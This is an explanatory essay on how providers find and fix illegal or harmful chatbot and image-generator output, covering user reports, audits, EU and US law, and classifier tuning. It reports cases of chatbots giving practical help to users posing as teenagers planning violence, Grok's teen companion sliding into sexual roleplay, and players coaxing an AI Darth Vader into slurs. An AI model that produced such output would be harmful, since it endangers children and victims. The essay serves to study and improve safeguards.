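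Players soon got Vader to swear and use slurs. In one clip, he repeated a streamer's swear word while scolding her for vulgarity. A classifier that judged the reply's meaning might well have allowed it because it was a rebuke, but Epic presumably did not want the word in a game that many children play. Clips spread on social media, and Epic said it had released a fix within 30 minutes of the swearing.

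Epic's statement didn't explain the fix. A list of forbidden words would be one quick solution, because Vader's replies existed as text before the software turned them into speech. There is no such list for pictures. Epic also ran the game itself and had an obvious commercial reason to act. Even so, it was much faster than X, which took 11 days to restrict Grok's editing feature to paying users. Grok produced an average of about 190 sexualised pictures a minute, so even a response as fast as Epic's would have come after some 5,700 pictures.

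Vader's language was offensive, and Epic didn't want it in the game, but it wasn't necessarily illegal. Swearing in a game is lawful in most places. Slurs are generally lawful in the United States, while some other countries punish them in certain circumstances, such as when they incite hatred. The incident is therefore evidence about enforcing a company's policy, and only indirectly about preventing illegal output.

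The clips prove that Vader's safeguard could fail, but they are weak evidence of how often it did. Players who got an ordinary reply had no reason to post it, streamers were trying to make him say something outrageous, and the clips don't show how many conversations there were in total. The 30 minutes may also be a poor guide to how fast Epic would fix a failure that happened only in private conversations.

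### An audit of ten chatbots

Auditors can calculate a rate by choosing the prompts in advance and counting every answer. CCDH did this with CNN for *Killer Apps*, published in March 2026. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys who were planning violence, such as a school shooting or the assassination of a politician. They put the same scenarios to ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and collected 72 answers from each, for a total of 720.

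Eight of the ten chatbots gave practical help in more than half of their answers. Perplexity did so every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, a difference of two answers. Claude refused most often, in 68% of cases, and was the only one that reliably discouraged the user from violence.

Every chatbot got the same questions, so the large differences are unlikely to be chance, and they show that better behaviour was technically possible. But the percentages apply only to these scenarios, and the audit can't show how many users ask such questions. If one user in a million does, a chatbot that fails 97% of the time gives about one failing answer per million users. Each chatbot's 72 answers also aren't independent tests, since several came from the same conversation.

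Much of the help was lawful information. ChatGPT, for example, provided a map of a school campus to a user who had shown interest in school violence. Most requests for a campus map are harmless, and a chatbot that supplies one doesn't commit a crime merely because the user is planning a crime. The earlier conversation made the answer dangerous, and a safeguard that checks each request on its own would miss that context. This may be one reason why a chatbot can do well in its developer's tests and badly in an audit like this.

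Longer conversations can reveal further problems. *Grok and @grok on X*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews products for families, found that Grok's safety precautions failed even in Kids Mode. After an extended chat, Grok's companion character for teenagers, Good Rudi, began to answer in the voices of the adult companions and gave access to sexual roleplay, which a set of short prompts would probably have missed. The sexual content may well be lawful for adults, so this too is mainly evidence of harm and of the product not being as safe as promised.

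The companies' replies to *Killer Apps* show how quickly an audit can go out of date. Meta said it had made a fix, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's safety features, and Google and OpenAI said they had since released newer models. These changes may have been real improvements, but none of the companies included a failure rate on the same prompts in their replies. An outsider could run the 72 tests on each new model, preferably with scenarios the companies haven't seen.

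## What happens to a user report, and what reports catch

CCDH's auditors collected 72 answers from each chatbot. Users, however, see every answer that gets past a chatbot's safeguards, so they can report failures that no tester thought to look for. But a report does little good unless the provider can work out what happened and change the system.

Suppose a user uploads a holiday photo of herself and an adult friend in swimwear, and asks an image tool to replace the grey sky with a sunny one. The tool does so, but it also removes the friend's swimwear. The friend is identifiable and never consented, so the result is non-consensual intimate material, even though the user didn't ask for it and nobody else has seen it. The user decides to report it.

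### From the button to a decision

A ChatGPT user can report a message by tapping the thumbs-down icon under it, then "Select an issue" and "Safety or Legal concern", according to an OpenAI help page. Some users probably think the thumbs-down is only for complaints about quality and never find the legal option. Users can also send links through OpenAI's *Report Content* web form and say whether they believe the content is illegal.

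Mistral AI, the French company behind the chatbot Le Chat, has a longer form. According to its *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, reporters choose a category, give the full web address of the conversation, describe the content and explain why they think it is illegal or breaks the rules. They also select their country so that Mistral can apply the right law. An upset user may give up halfway through, but a reviewer can do much more with a completed form than with a thumbs-down.

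The user can't supply everything the provider needs, because the same request can produce a different picture each time. Suppose a request for a sunny sky goes wrong once in 200 attempts. A reviewer who repeats it ten times has about a 5% chance of seeing the problem, and may conclude that the user made it up. The software should therefore save the original photo, the prompt and the resulting picture, along with the model version and the filter's settings and scores.

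Finding the exchange that a user reported is harder when two companies are involved, because a game studio may receive the report while the company that runs the model has the logs. OpenAI recommends that developers send each request with a "safety identifier", a code that stands for one user without revealing an email address. If the studio keeps the same code with the report, the two companies can find the right exchange. The identifier also lets OpenAI act against one abusive user without cutting off the whole game.

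The same guidance recommends sending reports to a queue that someone monitors. Developers should decide in advance who reviews reports, who can impose penalties and how urgent cases move up the queue. If 500 reports are waiting and each takes five minutes to review, the last one waits for almost 42 hours of work. A child in immediate danger can't wait that long, and the guidance advises developers to refer such cases to the emergency services. For ChatGPT, OpenAI uses automated systems and trained staff to review reports.

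OpenAI's reviewers first check reported content against the company's terms. They consider the law only if the content doesn't break those terms and someone has alleged that it is illegal, according to OpenAI's 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). This saves time, because the terms prohibit most illegal content and reviewers needn't know the laws of all 27 EU countries. But it means that the company can confirm a report without deciding whether the output was illegal.

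OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists penalties that include warning the user, closing the account, disabling a shared link and restricting access to a *GPT*, a customised version of ChatGPT that users can publish. None of these would help with the holiday photo, because the user did nothing wrong and hasn't shared the picture. She could even get into trouble if the provider automatically tracks each account's policy violations and sends warnings, as OpenAI did in 2024. Such a provider should make sure that output doesn't count against the user who reports it.

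### Referral, notice and appeal

If the friend were 15, the picture might be CSAM. US providers that learn of apparent CSAM have to report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. OpenAI says its reports may include the illegal content and information about the user and the child. NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to the police.

OpenAI's guidance recommends including as much information as possible to help identify the suspect, such as IP addresses and device IDs. In this case, those details would point to the woman who reported the fault. The provider would also need to explain that she had only asked for a different sky, or the police might treat her as an offender.

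OpenAI promises to tell reporters, "as appropriate", whether it took action. For UK users, OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* sets a target of 10 business days for reviewing most reports, but OpenAI contacts the reporter only if it needs more information or has some to share. A user who hears nothing can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem, rejected the report or never read it.

CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test of the web form in September 2025. Researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and had two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. They then reported each of the 20 most harmful answers separately. Within two weeks, OpenAI had replied to one report, without making clear which one.

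One reply to 20 reports is compatible with a true reply rate of up to about 25%. The reports weren't independent. They all came from one account and concerned two conversations, so OpenAI may have handled them as one case. The answers were harmful but not necessarily illegal. The test measured replies, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI changed anything. Repeating the original prompts a month later would have been a better way to check for changes.

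According to OpenAI's help page on account restrictions, users can appeal a warning, suspension or account closure, normally through a link in the notification email. In 2024, a person reviewed each appeal against a closure. Appealing is harder for people who report content, because someone who gets no decision doesn't know what to appeal against.

### Removing a copy and preventing the next one

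Deleting an illegal picture solves much of the problem on a social network, but an image generator can make another one a minute later, so its provider also has to change the filter or the model.

The provider first has to find out how often the request fails and why. Perhaps the model mistakes swimwear for skin when the two are close in colour, whatever the sky looks like. The provider could try different skies, clothes and people, using photos from adults who have agreed to the test. It then keeps the original request and the variants that fail as tests to rerun whenever it changes the model.

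The provider can also add the pictures to the classifier's training data, although one more example will hardly affect a classifier trained on tens of thousands. The provider generally can't collect CSAM itself, so for that material it may have to rely on changes to the prompt filter and on organisations such as NCMEC.

Lowering the classifier's threshold is quicker. If the classifier blocks pictures that score at least 0.70 and the friend's picture scored 0.62, a threshold of 0.60 would have stopped it. But if 5,000 lawful pictures a day score between 0.60 and 0.70, the lower threshold would block those too. The provider could instead lower the threshold only for edits of uploaded photos. If those edits make up 4% of the 5,000, the change would block about 200 lawful pictures a day.

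The provider then has to check whether the change worked. Ten repeats without a failure would show very little, because the old version would have passed that test 95% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is now below 1 in 200, the provider needs about 600 attempts without a failure. It should also repeat a set of ordinary requests, such as beach photos and medical pictures, to find out what else the new setting blocks.

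It is unclear how often companies take these steps. Under Mistral's terms, anyone who reports content gives the company the right to use the input and output to improve its services, for example to help prevent the same illegal content from appearing again. According to OpenAI's help page, the company may add filters after a report, but mainly to stop ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources. Neither commitment includes a deadline or a promise to repeat the request, which a provider would need in order to show that it corrects reported misuse, as the EU's AI Act requires.

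### Warnings and suspensions

OpenAI's newest measures target users who look for CSAM, so they don't depend on user reports. Since November 2026, ChatGPT has interrupted such attempts with a warning that explains the consequences and suggests where to get help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and suspends access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, although specialist support remains available. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

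The suspension slows down people who keep trying. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 3% success rate per attempt had a 95% chance of getting past the safeguard within 100 attempts. If the system detected every failure and suspended the account for 24 hours after each one, the attacker could make only about 30 attempts in a month, with a 60% chance of getting past the safeguard at least once. The chance would be lower in practice, because OpenAI would probably close the account well before the thirtieth warning. Someone with several accounts could still try more often.

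The warning is meant to change users' behavior, and OpenAI developed it with input from specialists who had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. OpenAI could test whether it works by comparing how many users try again after a warning with how many try again after an ordinary refusal. It would have to follow them for longer than the 24-hour suspension, because suspended users can't log in to try again.

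Automatic penalties can also hit the wrong person. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes losing a ChatGPT account that the user says was only for programming. The user suspects that a moderation bot triggered the ban by using the account to inspect chat messages and delete prohibited ones. Nobody has confirmed this story, but the explanation is plausible because a moderation tool has to process the kind of text that a classifier is meant to detect.

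### What the Digital Services Act adds

The DSA is the main EU law on what a service must do with a report. Article 16 requires hosting services to have a notice-and-action procedure. A complete report gives the reasons, the exact location of the content and a statement of good faith. Reporters must also give their name and email address, except when the report concerns CSAM. Mistral's form follows these requirements almost item by item.

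The service then has to confirm that it received the report, assess it carefully and objectively, and tell the reporter what it decided. There is no fixed deadline, but it has to do this "without undue delay". Hosting services normally aren't liable for illegal content they don't know about, but they can lose this protection if they leave content online after a report makes its illegality obvious.

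It is unclear whether these rules cover the holiday photo. The DSA defines hosting as storing information that users provide. The woman provided a photo and a request, but the model produced the nudity. The picture may not have a web address either. OpenAI still offers an Article 16 form, according to its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. It prefers messages in English and translates others with internal tools, which could be a problem when an insult or threat depends on its exact wording.

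The rules fit better once a user shares a conversation, because the shared page has a web address and other people can see it. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* explains that people can report a shared link without signing in, which is important for someone like the friend, who may not have an account.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot subject to the DSA's strictest rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). It classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search features averaged about 185.6 million in the six months to the end of September. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

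OpenAI will then have the same duty as X to assess the risks from its service. Those risks include the spread of illegal content, according to another law firm, Slaughter and May. A serious assessment would have to examine whether reports lead to fixes, because a reporting system that doesn't work increases the risk. However, the designation doesn't set a deadline for handling individual reports.

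It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that retrieves, combines and presents information, including from the web. This description fits an answer based on a web search much better than it fits a picture made from a user's own photo without any search.

*What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?* (Yokota, 2026) treats preventing this content, getting a post removed and obtaining support as separate matters. If an authority fined the provider of an image tool under the AI Act, copies of a victim's picture would stay on other websites, and removing those copies wouldn't fix the tool.

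### The Take It Down Act's 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026. Fines can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

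If the platform hasn't removed the image after 48 hours, the victim can complain on a website the FTC (2026) set up for this purpose. Victims can also use it to report platforms that have no process for removal requests. The 48-hour deadline is more concrete than the DSA's "undue delay", because a victim can prove with two dated screenshots that the platform missed it.

The Act does little about output that nobody has posted. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it mainly covers services that "primarily" provide a forum for users' content. A social network clearly qualifies, so the Act could apply to pictures that Grok posts on X. A private image tool probably doesn't qualify. The Act also covers services whose regular business includes making such images available, which might include some nudifier sites but wouldn't include an ordinary chatbot.

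The duty to remove copies also covers only identical ones. If someone posts ten versions of the friend's picture, each from a new run of the same request, no two will be identical, and the friend may have to find and report all ten. Even if the platform removes each one on time, the generator can keep producing more.

### What the companies' figures show

OpenAI publishes how many reports it sends to the CyberTipline. These are its totals for the first half of each year, taken from TechStory for 2024 and 2025 and from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* for 2026:

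| January to June | CyberTipline reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

The number of reports grew 79-fold between 2024 and 2025, but the number of pieces of content grew only 23-fold, so part of the increase in reports comes from a change in how OpenAI files them. Better detection and ChatGPT's many new users may explain more of it. OpenAI announced in April 2024 that it was working with Thorn, and it has since used Thorn's classifiers and a database of known CSAM to check the images and videos that people upload to its consumer services.

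The totals don't measure how often ChatGPT generated CSAM, because they can include material that users uploaded. OpenAI may also send several reports about the same user or file. It doesn't publish how many cases began with a user's report and how many with automated detection, which would be the most useful comparison here.

The EU requires more detail, but the figures are easy to misread. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts each notice under the category the reporter chose, even if the reviewer found a different violation. If users file 100 reports of illegal hate speech and OpenAI acts on 40, reviewers may have found spam or harassment in some of those 40, so the reporters weren't necessarily right about hate speech 40% of the time.

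The response times have a similar problem. For a broad category, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians without weighting them by the number of reports. If one subcategory had 1,000 reports and a median of two hours, and another had 10 reports and a median of 200 hours, the published figure would be 101 hours, even though almost all the reports were in the faster subcategory.

The data also cover the OpenAI Developer Forum, ChatGPT, its search function, GPTs and the video generator Sora 1. A count of notices may therefore combine notices about forum posts written by people with notices about answers written by a model. OpenAI counts warnings to users as suspensions, and a single piece of content can lead to several actions. OpenAI said in its 2024 report that all the content it moderated on its own initiative had broken its terms, so those figures can't show how much of the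 content was illegal.

Users can report only output that got past the filter, because they never see what it blocked. So even if the data cleanly separated user reports from automated detection, and automated systems found 99% of confirmed cases, the 1% found by users might include the failures that the company knows least about. The small share alone wouldn't show that the company could do without reports.

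For the same reason, reports can't measure the recall of the filter that was running at the time, but they can help test its replacement. Suppose a provider runs a new classifier on a month of output that users have already seen, and reviewers confirm that 900 of the flagged items were illegal. Users reported 50 illegal items in the same month, and the new classifier flags 30 of them. If *C* is the number the classifier found, *R* the number users reported and *B* the number found by both, the estimated total is

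*N* = *CR* / *B* = 900 × 50 / 30 = 1,500.

The classifier's estimated recall is 30/50, or 60%. With only 50 reports, sampling error alone means the total number of illegal items could be between about 1,200 and 1,900. The method also assumes that the reported items are typical of all the illegal ones, which is probably false, because people who deliberately get around a filter don't report themselves, and their disguised requests may also fool the new classifier. The true total could therefore be well above 1,500.

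### Evidence from social media

Most of what researchers know about reporting comes from social networks. In a 2022 Ofcom survey, two-thirds of people aged 13 to 24 had come across potentially harmful content online, but only about one in six reported it. Some thought reporting would make no difference.

These results may not apply to chatbots, mainly because many people can see the same post, while a private answer has one reader. If each reader has a 1% chance of reporting illegal content, a post seen by 100 people has a 63% chance of being reported at least once, and a private answer has a 1% chance. However, someone shocked by an answer to their own innocent question may be more likely to report it than someone scrolling past a stranger's post. It would take a survey of chatbot users to settle this.

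Studies of how companies handle reports first need to establish that the content was illegal. When HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online, tested reporting under the DSA, it had each post legally reviewed and classified as, for example, incitement to hatred or defamation (HateAid, 2025). It found structural problems in how the law works in practice, but its results aren't representative because it chose the posts by hand and from its own counselling cases.

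The same design would work for chatbots. Lawyers could select answers that are clearly illegal in one country. Testers could report them through the normal form, measure how long the provider takes to reply, and then repeat the prompts to see whether they still produce illegal answers. CCDH's test had no legal review and no second round of prompts.

Reports can also be malicious. In late 2021, Twitter banned users from posting photos of private individuals without consent. Far-right activists then urged their followers to report accounts that documented extremism. Twitter acknowledged that it had received many coordinated and malicious reports and that its staff had wrongly enforced the rule in several cases.

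A private conversation is a poor target for such a campaign because outsiders can't see it. GPTs, shared links and games are easier targets, particularly if a company hides content automatically after a certain number of reports. Training on reports creates another risk, which social networks don't face in quite the same form. If a provider trained its classifier on unreviewed reports, a group could report lawful answers about a religion or a political party until the chatbot stopped discussing it. Reviewers should confirm each report before anyone uses it for training. OpenAI can also penalise people who submit manifestly unfounded reports.

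Ordinary users sometimes find faults that the developer missed. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping software seemed to favour white faces, and they posted test pictures to demonstrate it. Twitter's own analysis later found a gap of 4 percentage points in favour of white people over Black people, and one of 8 points in favour of women over men. The users' most striking examples had suggested a much larger effect, but the company still largely stopped cropping photos automatically after its analysis. Although the software didn't generate anything, the case suggests that it is sensible for users to point out problems and for the company to measure them.

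### When nobody wants to report

The main objection to relying on user reports is that much illegal output is what the user wanted. The man xAI is suing had no reason to report the pictures he allegedly made. The people in such pictures may never see them, and one of the plaintiffs suing xAI learned about the pictures of her only after her father's arrest. For a private image tool, reports may miss nearly all deliberate misuse.

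Suppose a service produces 1,000 illegal outputs a month, 900 that users wanted and 100 that they got by accident. If users report 10% of the accidental outputs and none of the others, the provider hears about 10 outputs, or 1% of the total. A provider that judged its safeguards by the number of reports would underestimate the number of illegal outputs by a factor of 100.

But those 10 reports could be very useful. If a single fault, such as mistaking swimwear for skin, causes all 100 accidental outputs, the provider has a 99.997% chance of getting at least one report about it in a month. Fixing that fault protects the 90 people who didn't report it as well as the 10 who did. It may also remove a method that some of the deliberate users rely on, although they will probably look for another.

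Reports also help with problems the provider has no category for. A classifier trained to recognise nudity and violence won't recognise a forged confession in the voice of a real person, but someone who hears it may immediately realise what is wrong. Once the user who made an illegal picture shares it, other people, including the person depicted, can report it. A report that includes a copy of the picture may help the provider find the request that produced it.

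Specialists can find material that ordinary users would never report. In its guidance, OpenAI suggests that developers arrange to receive cases directly from hotlines such as the IWF. OpenAI also accepts reports from *trusted flaggers*, organisations designated by agreement or by law, but reviews them under the same rules as all other reports. If a child says that sexual images of them are on a service, OpenAI advises developers to direct the child to a specialist service, so the child doesn't have to argue with a company's complaints department. Examples include a service that the IWF runs with the NSPCC, a British children's charity, and NCMEC's equivalent.

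### The privacy cost of watching instead

To catch the other 99%, a provider has to monitor conversations that nobody has reported. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and debts, often because they don't want to tell another person. The cost to their privacy depends on how many lawful conversations reviewers have to read for each illegal one they find. With the earlier assumption that 1 output in 100,000 is illegal, the differences are enormous:

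| How reviewers choose what to read | Lawful outputs read for each illegal one |
|---|---|
| At random | about 100,000 |
| Flags from a classifier with 1% precision | about 100 |
| User reports, if half are correct | 1 |

A user who reports a conversation chooses to show it to the provider. Other people who appear in it, such as a friend in a holiday photo, may not have agreed to let a reviewer see them. The provider should therefore limit who can open such pictures and how long it keeps copies.

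A well-tuned classifier can do much better than 1%. When the AI company fal tested OpenAI's new CSAM classifier, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, Newsroom America reports. A provider gets this precision partly by reviewing only the highest-scoring images, so it misses illegal ones that score lower. Results also depend heavily on the service and the threshold. At another company, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

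Automated systems may detect a worrying phrase without determining what the user meant. For conversations about violence, OpenAI therefore looks at the context before deciding whether to dismiss a case, pass it on for closer review or ban the user. This protects a novelist from losing an account over a murder scene, but someone may have to read the draft to see that it is fiction.

In the United States, compulsory monitoring could also make prosecutions harder. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but not searches a company chooses to make. If the government pressures a company to search its users' files, a defendant can argue that the company was acting for the government and needed a warrant. In Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025), Pfefferkorn warns that an FTC settlement with a platform that had done "little to block" CSAM has put such prosecutions at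 risk. A user's voluntary report of a chatbot's output doesn't raise this problem.

A provider can monitor output while intruding less on privacy. Software can score each output and discard low scores, so that reviewers see only reported conversations and those with the highest scores. The provider could estimate what this misses by paying volunteers to share their ordinary conversations for review. These would reveal a good deal about accidental illegal output, but people who use a chatbot to make illegal pictures are unlikely to sign up.
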